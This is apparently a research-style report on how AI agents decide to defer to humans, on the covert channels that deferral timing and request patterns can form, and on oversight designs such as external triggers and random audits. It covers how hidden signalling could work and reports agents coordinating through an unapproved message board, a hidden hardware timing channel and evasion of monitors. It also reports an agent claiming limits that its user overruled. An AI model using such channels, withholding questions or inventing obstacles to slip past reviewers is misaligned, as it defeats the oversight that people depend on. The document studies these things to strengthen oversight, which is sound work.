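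Suppose an agent knows how much computing a job needs, and a human decides how much to buy. The job is equally likely to need any amount from £0 to £100. The human wants to spend exactly what the job needs, but the agent wants her to spend £10 more. If she believed the agent's exact figures, it would add £10 to each one, so a rational human who knows this won't take them at face value.

A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the agent says "small" when the job needs less than £30 and "large" otherwise, and she responds by spending £15 or £65, the middle of each range. When the job needs exactly £30, the agent would like her to spend £40, which is halfway between the two amounts. It prefers £15 if the job needs less than £30 and £65 if it needs more, so it has no reason to lie. With a £10 difference in aims, at most two distinct messages can be credible. Once the difference reaches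 £25, nothing the agent says is credible.

She could also let the agent decide. Dessein (2002) compared delegation with asking for advice. If the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error, the average harm in the example is 833 if she ignores the agent, 308 if she follows its vague advice and 100 if she lets it spend the extra £10 each time. Delegation is better than ignoring the agent until the difference in aims reaches about £29. Asking a human is therefore not always safer than letting the system act, even when the human's and the system's aims differ.

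All this assumes that the human knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. If she believed every figure, she would in effect be letting the agent decide. That would work well enough with a difference of £10, but she could lose far more if the difference was large and she didn't know it.

Dworczak and Smolin (2026) consider an adviser who tells the truth with a known probability and may otherwise say anything. They look for the rule that gives the human the best result in the worst case. Under this rule, the human accepts the adviser's reported beliefs within a certain range and treats anything more extreme as the edge of that range. If the range for some risk were 20% to 60%, the human would treat a report of 90% as 60%. This limits what a dishonest adviser can achieve with an alarming request, but it also weakens honest warnings like the one from Tong's robot.

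Making people better at interpreting advice may not be enough either. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models political advice from AI and finds that greater sophistication can help people interpret advice but make the communication itself worse.

### Delegating when the AI's aims are unknown

A person who uses an AI system usually doesn't know how far its aims differ from hers. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when she should let it decide anyway. They prove that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if its values and beliefs are almost perfectly aligned with hers. Handing over a particular kind of decision can make sense despite considerable misalignment if the AI is much better informed than she is. Both results assume that the human and the AI are perfectly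 rational.

Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable AI will face different decisions from the ones its user would have faced. Similarly, a system that chooses which cases to defer determines which decisions its overseer faces, so her experience with its past requests may tell her little about the next one.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) assumes an AI that is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile. Suppose a treatment would help 40 patients in a group of 100 and harm the other 60. Each patient it helps counts as +1, each one it harms as −1 and each untreated patient as 0. Without more information, the best choice is to treat nobody. An AI with access to medical records might be able to identify the patients the treatment would help, so the hospital lets it choose 25 people to treat. The score could then range from +25, if all 25 benefit, to −25, if a hostile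 AI picks only people the treatment will harm.

Lowering the limit to 10 would reduce both figures to 10, so the limit alone doesn't improve the trade-off. The hospital can improve it by choosing which records the AI sees. Suppose these records could show that a patient is certain to benefit, but never that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 20%. The best case is still +25, but a hostile AI can no longer find 25 people who are sure to be harmed. The worst it can do is pick 25 people with a 20% chance of benefiting. On average, 5 of them would benefit and 20 would be harmed, for a score of −15.

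Fudenberg and Liang show that this asymmetry is part of the best policy more generally. In groups that a treatment probably won't help, the hospital should never restrict how strongly the records can point to benefit, but may want to restrict how strongly they can point to harm. The result doesn't depend on a human reading the AI's reports correctly, because the hospital sets the limits in advance.

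## How much a pattern of deferrals can tell an outside observer

Anyone who notices a help request, not just the person who answers it, learns that the system is unsure. An observer could learn more if the system timed the request to send a message. Computer security researchers have studied such leaks for over fifty years. They usually calculate how much information could leak in the worst case, because stopping the leak completely is rarely practical.

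### From a program's bill to a limit in bits

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the customer blocks all messages and shared files, the program's owner still has to receive a bill, and the bill could encode some of the data. With a suitably restricted form of bill, Lampson thought, this leak would shrink to "a few bits or tens of bits". (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

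Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and kept the term "covert channel" for paths that nobody meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the computer's speed. A help request is like the bill because it has to go out. But nobody designs the pattern of requests to inform outsiders, so the pattern is a covert channel to them.

Lampson's full remedy is to let the customer determine in advance everything that enters such a channel, even if the computer has to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity. Because this can be very inefficient, he suggested that a customer who could accept some leakage might only limit how much information the channel can carry.

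Limits of this kind became standard practice. Under US guidelines, developers were to remove channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where possible, slow the rest to 1 bit per second or less, and ignore any below 0.1. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, questions these figures because the harm from a leak depends on what is leaked. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key leaks in under 11 minutes. In an hour, a channel 100,000 times faster would leak less than 0.2% of an archive of 10,000 satellite images.

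*AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that runs AI agents, also accepts that covert channels can't be eliminated, and aims to keep their data rate low. It notes that an agent's choice of whether to call an interface can carry information.

### Counting the possible patterns

The most information a pattern of deferrals can carry depends on how many different patterns an observer could see. If a system makes exactly one request in a million steps, there are a million possible patterns, one for each step, so the pattern can distinguish at most a million messages. That is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits of information, the same amount as in a six-digit number.

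For a system that defers a share p of its cases, the most that each case can reveal on average is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

−log₂(p) measures in bits how surprising a deferral is, and −log₂(1 − p) measures how surprising it is when the model handles a case itself. The formula weights each value by how often that outcome happens. At a deferral rate p of 5%, a deferral carries 4.32 bits and a case the model handles itself carries 0.074 bits, so the average is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits per case.

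| Deferral rate | Most bits per case | Most bits in 1,000 cases | Most bits per deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 286 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 81 | 8.1 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 11 | 11.4 |

Rarer deferrals are more surprising, so each can carry more information. Cutting the deferral rate from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of the deferrals but lowers the upper bound on information per case by only 72%. At a 5% rate, the pattern could in principle reveal a 64-bit key within 224 cases, and at 1% doing so would take about 790.

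A real system would send much less than this, because it would also have to defer the cases it found hard and handle the easy ones. It could use only the remaining choices to send a message.

Deferrals of hard cases can also reveal information, even if the system isn't trying to signal anything. Millen (1987) describes an approach in which information flows whenever one user can deduce something about another's inputs from what they see. Suppose a lender's model defers 20% of applicants from one group and 4% from another group of the same size. For someone who learns that the model deferred a particular applicant, the probability that the applicant belongs to the first group rises from 50% to 83%. The average leak is only about 0.05 bits per applicant, because most applicants aren't deferred and their decisions reveal little. A low average can therefore hide a serious leak about the applicants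 who are deferred.

### What the bound leaves out

The figures above cover only whether the system defers each case. If it can also choose among eight reviewers, and an observer can see which one it picks, each request can carry another 3 bits. For 50 requests in 1,000 cases, that is up to 150 bits on top of the original 286.

The system can also reveal information through the length of its delays. If an observer can distinguish four lengths, the system can reveal up to 2 bits each time it controls the delay. If it can delay the cases it handles itself as well as those it defers, its delays can reveal up to 2,000 bits over 1,000 cases, about seven times as much as the deferrals can.

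Free text can carry the most information. There are 27¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 letters and spaces, or 475 bits. Ordinary sentences carry much less because most of those strings are gibberish, but a few paragraphs could still carry more than anything in the table. The bounds on deferral patterns are therefore useful only if the observer can't read the requests or if the requests have a fixed form.

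### Are 20 bits dangerous?

Demski and Cohen disagreed about how much this matters for the consensus algorithm, which asks a human for help when its leading hypotheses disagree. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski warns that malign hypotheses could use their control over requests "to communicate with the outside world". He treats the existence of this channel as nearly enough to establish the danger, because he assumes that a sufficiently intelligent malign process could exploit any output it controls.

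Cohen replied that a malign hypothesis can send a signal through the timing of a request only once before the learner discards it, and that this signal carries about 20 bits. He asked Demski what he would actually do if he learned that a wise and trusted agent had arranged for a request at step 469,712. Cohen doubted that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction. He accepted that treating every channel as dangerous can be a good way to choose research problems, but he thought that as a claim about the world, it ignores the possibility that a 20-bit channel is safe and an unlimited one isn't. Demski answered that control over an output channel was still his main worry.

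Cohen's figure depends on the learner discarding the hypothesis after one request, but the dissenting hypothesis in the braking example could survive 22 requests. The placement of 22 requests among a million steps can carry up to 369 bits, which is still a small, finite amount but enough for five 64-bit keys.

The number of bits also matters less than what the observer already knows. Twenty bits can't contain a plan or a useful program, but they can identify one of a million plans the observer has prepared. A single bit would be enough to signal a waiting accomplice to start. A reviewer who hadn't agreed on anything in advance would probably see only an odd request, as Cohen suggests.

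Systems don't always need to agree on a code beforehand. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that pairs of language models could learn to pass a secret through the wording of ordinary messages, using feedback over many rounds. A hypothesis that gets only one request can't practise like this.

In security research, *A Survey and Taxonomy* draws a similar distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise and those that only a continuous, high-rate leak can. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show why the long-run rate can mislead when the secret is short. In their example, each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before, so the long-run rate is zero, yet the first four bits get through in 15 units of time. They recommend also asking how long a dangerous message would be, and how accurately and quickly it would have to arrive.

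By that standard, Cohen is more convincing about a single request to people who aren't expecting a message. Demski's caution makes more sense if the secret is short or someone is waiting for it, though he doesn't explain how a malign hypothesis would come to have an accomplice.

### Random requests as noise

Cohen also offered to add random requests, with a one-in-a-million chance at every step. An observer then can't be sure which requests are deliberate, but random requests this rare hide little information. Over a million steps there is one random request on average, and a 37% chance of none. If there is one, the observer sees two requests and has to guess which is deliberate, losing one bit. Averaged over every possible number of random requests, the loss is 0.83 bits, so a deliberate request can still carry about 19 of its original 20 bits.

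| Chance of a random request at each step | Random requests in a million steps | Most bits in one deliberate request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 19.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 19.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 1 in 8 | 125,000 | 3.0 |

Once random requests are common, removing each further bit from the channel requires doubling their number. Halving the channel from 20 bits to 10 would give people about 1,000 extra requests to answer.

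Noise works better for a system that already defers often. Suppose a forum's model may pass 5% of messages to moderators, and the operator replaces half of its choices with messages picked at random. The bound over 1,000 messages falls from 286 bits to 122, and the moderators' workload stays the same. The moderators would see fewer of the messages that are hard for the model, but the random ones could serve as spot checks. Random requests at Cohen's rate would lower the same bound by only 0.02 bits.

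Moskowitz and Kang describe a similar trade-off in a secure database, where an update goes through only if every user's copy accepts it. One user can signal to another by rejecting updates, and random rejections make the signal harder to read. With 15 users and a 10% chance that each rejects an update at random, their model implies that the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. Honest users then need almost five attempts on average to make one update.

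An operator who adds random requests can keep a private record of them. The random requests would still obscure the pattern for outsiders, but an auditor with access to the record could exclude them and examine the rest.

### Who could see the deferrals

Reviewers see the requests they receive, usually including the text, so a system could influence them through that text and would hardly need to encode a message in the pattern of deferrals. Customers see much less. A loan applicant may notice that a decision is taking longer than usual, but at a deferral rate of 5% one case reveals at most 0.29 bits of information on average. Many applicants would have to pool their observations to learn much from the pattern.

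Someone watching a network can often see when a system sends data and how much, even if the data is encrypted. *SkillWatermark* (2026) studies how add-on instructions could make agents leak information through their network traffic. It reports that an observer can tell from the traffic alone whether an agent searched the web or answered directly. The traffic might also show when an agent pauses to wait for a human, unless other delays hide the pause.

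Websites can also learn from the requests an agent sends them. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), test websites used instructions to draw private information out of an agent's behaviour. When they relied on the timing of its requests, they recovered the information correctly 58.6% of the time, and 26.1% of the bits were wrong. If those errors were random and equally likely for 0s and 1s, each bit received would carry only about 0.17 bits of information. A help request normally goes to an overseer instead of a website, so a website would have to infer it from a gap in the agent's activity.

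A bystander at a junction sees only a few of a company's driverless taxis and may not know whether one that stops has asked for help or is stuck in traffic. Someone with access to the company's request log could learn far more.

Companies could publish their total number of help requests without allowing much signalling. A single monthly figure between zero and a million could carry at most about 20 bits. The driverless-car companies that refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars ask for help may have had commercial reasons, but the risk of signalling would be a poor reason to refuse.

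### Whether anyone has found such a signal

There is no known case of an AI system using its deferrals or help requests to send a hidden message, but AI agents have communicated without permission in other ways. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, 1,206 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent over 70,000 messages.

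Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that OpenAI's agents communicated through timing differences in shared hardware in a later security test. Huxiu's *Agent是关不住的* (2026) describes the channels as slow and says researchers had asked the agents to look for weaknesses in their isolation.

Both cases make it more plausible that a capable agent could find a use for an unintended channel. They are weaker evidence that an agent would use its deferrals this way, because a message board can carry far more information than deferrals can. Deferrals would be more attractive to a system that had no better way to reach anyone outside.

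The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Lampson pointed out that a program that leaks data generally leaves no evidence of it, unlike one that gives wrong results. Gligor adds that a sender can encrypt a message before leaking it, so an auditor usually can't tell the message from noise by reading the log. An auditor could look for deferrals that the difficulty of the cases doesn't explain, but would find many innocent ones, because models often misjudge what they can handle. An upper limit on how much the deferrals could reveal is much easier to calculate, because it requires only the deferral rate and a count of the other choices an observer could see.

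## When language-model agents ask and when they stay silent

An auditor needs to know how language models ordinarily behave before treating an odd pattern of deferrals as suspicious. Measurements from 2026 show that models differ widely, often fail to ask questions they should ask, and often guess. Nobody appears to have measured whether a model changes its deferrals to bring about an outcome it prefers.

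### The point at which a model escalates

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied models that make a yes-or-no prediction, then either act on it or escalate, which means deferring the decision to a human. Escalating takes some of the human's time, which is a smaller loss than acting on a wrong prediction. Acting on a right prediction causes no loss.

By Chow's rule, if an error is R times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, which is 75% when R = 4. A model that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points would then act on cases where its true chance is only 65%. Acting in those cases is, on average, 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times as bad as escalating.

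The tasks came from records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. The model usually also saw how well a simple rule worked on similar cases, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It made its prediction and then, in a second turn, decided whether to act or escalate.

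DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different stated accuracies to estimate the accuracy at which each of eight models would escalate half the time. The last column of the table converts each estimate into the value of R that would make it the best threshold.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Matching cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
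| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite value |

(A figure over 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means that the model would still escalate more than half of its cases if the stated accuracy were perfect.)

Model size doesn't predict the threshold at which a model escalates. The larger Qwen model escalates more readily than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini escalates less readily than the smaller GPT-5-nano. In these runs nobody had told the models how to weigh errors against escalations, so none of the thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another could greatly change how often people get involved, even if it kept the same instructions.

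DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inference assumes that the model's threshold for escalating stays the same without the figure. The inferred estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its inferred accuracy was 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. An auditor who looked only at those loans might suspect that someone had made the model artificially uncertain, as the dishonest lender does in Rabanser and colleagues' scenario, although there is no sign that anyone did.

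None of the eight models is among the strongest of late 2026, and agents doing real work rarely face a clear yes-or-no choice. The exact thresholds will therefore soon be out of date, but the advice to measure a model's threshold before relying on it should stay useful for longer.

### What instructions and training changed

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad errors are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, and counted how often each model made the better choice given that ratio.

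| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Costs stated | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning, no mention of costs | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| More reasoning and costs stated | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved until it was both given the costs and allowed to reason about them. With reasoning alone, the model made more accurate predictions but also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases.

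Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by R and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in 98 to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

Without the accuracy figure, the model was right only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85%. At R = 50 the threshold is 98%, so any estimate in that range leads the model to escalate, and the made-up number does no harm. At R = 4 the threshold is 75%, and the model was right 48 to 68% of the time.

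The training therefore taught the model to apply a rule but not to judge its own accuracy. This helps oversight because an operator can set the threshold, but it also lets whoever supplies the accuracy figure, such as the maker of a tool the agent consults, control when the agent escalates.

### Asking often and asking well

Agents that carry out long tasks also have to notice that something is missing before they can ask about it. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask for clarification when asking is worth the trouble. Its agent asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how well they judged when to ask, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of whether it asks the right ones.

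*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tries to capture both. Each task contains blockers, which are gaps that the agent can resolve only by asking a simulated human. The score combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a blocker, with recall, the share of blockers it resolves:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, may resolve all four, but its precision is 8% and its score is 15%. An agent that asks one good question has 100% precision and 25% recall, for a score of 40%.

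This works well against spam and general silence, but less well against an agent that is selective about what it asks. If an agent asked about three harmless gaps and kept quiet about a fourth that could destroy a customer's data, it would score 86%. To catch that, a benchmark would have to weight blockers by the harm silence could cause.

Other benchmarks suggest that agents often fail to ask necessary questions and that the model is only part of the reason. According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding methods that let the model decide whether to ask often miss such questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, and it finds more of the necessary ones than Claude Code does alone. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed information from 48 tasks and varied both the model and the harness, the software that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. The same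 change of harness could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. An investigator who finds that an agent has stopped asking should therefore check whether the harness was updated before suspecting the model.

The options offered in a question matter too. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project to speed up code for graphics processors in which Claude Code put 35 structured questions to the human in charge, 24 of which included the option of stopping or accepting the current state. Claude Code also asserted 126 times in its messages that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. Every large improvement came after the human had rejected such a limit or pointed the agent to another part of the system.

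Someone who trusted the menu might have stopped early. But the data come from one project with no comparison group, so they can't show that the menu influenced anyone, and offering a way to stop is often just polite.

### How often agents ask at work

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5% and objected to its finished work in about 46%. The rate of questions stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and was nearly the same in sessions where the agent wrote almost all of the final code as in sessions where people wrote it themselves.

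These figures conflict with those from Anthropic, which found that Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the gap surprising and don't explain it. The developers in their study were early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from one code repository. Anthropic drew on 500,000 sessions from its whole user base, mostly from an earlier period. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, but the difference in users could easily explain a gap this large.

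How often agents ask varies with the type of work. In data from Baumann and colleagues, agents asked in 6.8% of turns when the job was to write or change code, and in 2.7% when it was to explain or test it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is consistent with an agent having some sense of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

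Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for these stops. In 35% of them, the largest group, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches it had proposed. In another 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval before an action. A slanted question would be easiest to ask in the first group, where Claude wrote the options itself, but nothing in the data suggests that the options were slanted.

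Neither source measured how often the agent should have asked. Asking on 3% of turns would be ideal if the other 97% needed no question. Users' frequent objections suggest that some of those turns did need one, but many users may have been correcting ordinary bugs that no question would have prevented.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A model that answers factual questions can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models fail to do this. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part, or declined.

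In autumn 2026 this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. A highly accurate model can therefore still be poor at indicating when it can't answer a question.

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines or partly answers the other 16, while the one with a rate of 4% gives only about 2 wrong answers. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero, so the rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

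Models guess partly because of how people grade them, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can never lower the score. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that knows none of the answers would average 25 points by guessing and get 0 by always answering "I don't know". Developers who select or train models for high scores on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

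If a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores 0, the model faces Chow's trade-off again and should answer only if its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 75% when k = 3. AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers but not refusals in its main score, so a model can't improve that score by guessing wildly.

In 2025, *AbstentionBench* found that leading models often answered questions they should have declined, such as those with a false premise, and that training models to reason tended to make this worse.

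The same incentive can affect agents. If a test rewards only finished tasks and no one can reply, an agent that stops to ask will fail where a lucky guess would have passed. Training on many such tests could teach an agent to stay silent, even though nobody wanted that and the agent has no hidden aim. But if training rewards questions, a model may learn to express doubt at the right times without making fewer mistakes, a risk Lin and colleagues raised.

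### The missing evidence on intent

Miscalibration, software settings and incentives to guess can explain all the behaviour described so far. Showing intent would require evidence that a model asks more or less often because of what the answer will lead to, or because it recognises that it is being tested. No one seems to have published measurements of either.

The nearest result comes from *Value Leakage* (2026), which gave models a task that led to a donation and found that how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. A model that works harder for a recipient it favours might also ask for help at different points, since asking is one way to stop working. This is a guess, because persistence and deferral are different behaviours.

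There is also some evidence that agents avoid oversight in other ways. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found severe evasion of monitors in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. This makes it easier to imagine agents staying silent to avoid oversight, but it doesn't show that any of those agents withheld a question.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports December 2026 findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which indicate that a model's visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. If an agent's reasoning says that it asked for help because a case was ambiguous, an auditor should treat that as a claim to check. Reasoning that openly describes a plan to mislead someone would still be strong evidence, but the absence of such reasoning now counts for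 less.

### A test with matched cases

Testing the model's behaviour is a better way to check. A researcher could give the same model pairs of equally difficult cases that differ only in what happens if it defers. Suppose an agent sorts insurance claims, and the company donates a dollar to charity each time the agent passes a claim to a human. In one version of each claim, the money goes to a charity the model has rated highly, and in the other, to one it has rated poorly. The claim, the reviewer and the consequences of an error stay the same.

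The consequence has to be one that the agent ought to ignore, as it should ignore the charity when handling a claim. A model that escalates more when errors become more serious is only following the rule in *Act or Escalate?*. *LHAW* (2026) varies how burdensome asking a question seems to the agent. This is useful for studying judgement but can't reveal a hidden preference, because a sensible agent should take that burden into account.

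The researcher would also have to confirm that the two versions are equally hard, because even an irrelevant sentence can distract a model. One way is to run both with no option to defer and compare the model's accuracy. Swapping the charities between versions and describing them in several ways would help rule out a reaction to particular words.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) shows how to score paired test cases. An assistant makes a proposal, which the user accepts in one version and ignores in the other, and the same situation later comes up in both. The assistant gets credit only if it acts when the user accepted the proposal and asks when the user ignored it, so an assistant that always asks gets no credit. In the insurance test, the right choice is the same in both versions, so the researcher would look for pairs in which the agent chose differently.

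Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of claims. The agent defers both versions in 80 pairs, only the favoured-charity version in 40, and only the other version in 20. It therefore defers 12% of the favoured-charity versions and 10% of the others, a difference that would look unremarkable in a monthly report. But if the charity had no effect, the 60 pairs in which the agent defers only one version should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time.

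Repeating that result with new claims would be good evidence that the charity influenced the deferrals. It wouldn't show that the model had planned anything, since training could have given it a mild bias that affects when it defers without any reasoning about outcomes.

To find out whether a model defers differently when it recognises a test, a researcher could vary the signs of testing, for example by placing the same problem in an obvious exam and in a realistic work session. Recorded sessions like those in SWE-chat could supply the realistic sessions. But a capable model might recognise both as tests and behave equally well in each, so finding no difference would be much weaker evidence than finding one.

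## Designs that take the timing out of the model's hands

Finding out why a model asks for help can take hundreds of matched cases, and the answer may still be unclear. An operator can avoid some of that work by giving the model less control over when people get involved. There are at least nine ways to do this. All have drawbacks, and some make one kind of misuse harder but another easier.

Better accuracy alone will rarely justify those drawbacks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that the best arrangement in a fact-checking experiment let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest. With GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, people would get 45.5% of the statements, and accuracy would be 2.3 percentage points higher than if the AI decided everything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the paper estimates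 that people would get 13.9% of the statements and add only 0.4 points.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this comparison was exploratory. As models improve, human review becomes mainly a safeguard against rare failures, including deliberate ones.

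### A trigger outside the model

The most direct measure is to let something other than the model decide which cases go to a human. This could be a separate program that scores the model's work, or a rule that sends every loan application above a certain size to a person. The model then can't flood reviewers with requests, choose when to hand over a case, or keep a case that the rule covers.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this idea to donated kidneys. Its system uses 113 readable rules, which clinicians could review in advance instead of auditing 21,574 individual organs. For each rule, the reviewer can let the system decide, send every organ under that rule to a physician, or flag the opposite action for consideration. In a trial with a language model standing in for the clinicians, these outcomes applied to 62, 43 and 8 rules respectively. The trial shows how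 such a review could work, but it doesn't show that the outcomes were right.

Fixed triggers can become outdated. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a live trial of Google's mammography system at 12 sites. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's threshold had to be reset.

A trigger that relies on the model's own confidence also gives the model, or whoever sets it up, a good deal of control over which answers people review. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight set-ups of GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister by topic, and flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for review. The set-ups were almost equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The set-up with the lowest share had the model reason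 before answering, and nearly a third of its answers disagreed with the human coders. The score may not have measured confidence in the final answer, because the procedure could take it from an earlier point in the text. Even so, someone could change how many cases people see by editing the prompt, without changing the threshold.

Outsiders can still manipulate the inputs to an external trigger, as the attacker in the ConfGuard study did to force escalations. The trigger also doesn't prevent the model from slanting the wording if the model still writes the request.

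### Checks that ignore what the model says

An operator can send a random share of cases to humans before any decision takes effect, whatever the model says. The model can't prevent these reviews by staying silent, and reviewers can stop a harmful decision. The reviews also immediately add to the reviewers' workload. If a model handles 1,000 cases and defers 50, sending people a random 10% of the other 950 raises the number of requests from 50 to 145. If a reviewer can clear 60 requests an hour, an increase from 45 to 55 incoming requests an hour lengthens the average wait from 3 minutes to 11.

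Auditing a sample of kept cases afterwards is easier to schedule, because it can wait until reviewers are free, but it can't undo an irreversible decision. With either method, the random draw should come after the model has committed itself, so that the model can't behave differently on the cases people will check.

Hiding the model's verdict from the people doing the checking may also help. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found that German radiologists spent 43% less time on examinations that an AI system had tagged as normal. Many of these were probably easier to read, but the tag may also have encouraged the radiologists to hurry.

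*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that combines a confidence threshold with random checks. People review every case below the threshold and a random share of the cases above it. When a random check finds an error, the threshold rises, so people review more cases. When people find an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. If the operator randomly checks 10% of the cases above the threshold and wants at most 10% of all errors to escape review, an error found above the threshold moves the threshold 80 times as far as one found below. The large step makes up for the errors that the random checks miss.

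Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n,

where η sets the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the share of random checks and n is the expected number of errors. With η = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this is 30/n. After 3,000 errors, the share is within one percentage point of the target. After 20 errors, the bound is 150 percentage points, which is no guarantee at all.

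The proof holds even if the confidence scores are useless and the system adapts to past audits, but it assumes that the auditor is always right. The method offers strong protection against frequent errors, but very little against a system that stays silent only a few times.

### When the silence is rare

The chance of catching a withheld deferral depends on how many there are. If auditors check a random share s of the kept cases, and k of those cases are ones the model should have passed on, then

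chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

With 10% checked and 20 withheld deferrals, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

| Withheld deferrals | Chance of at least one hit when auditors check 10% | Share they must check for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 65% | 21% |
| 3 | 27% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

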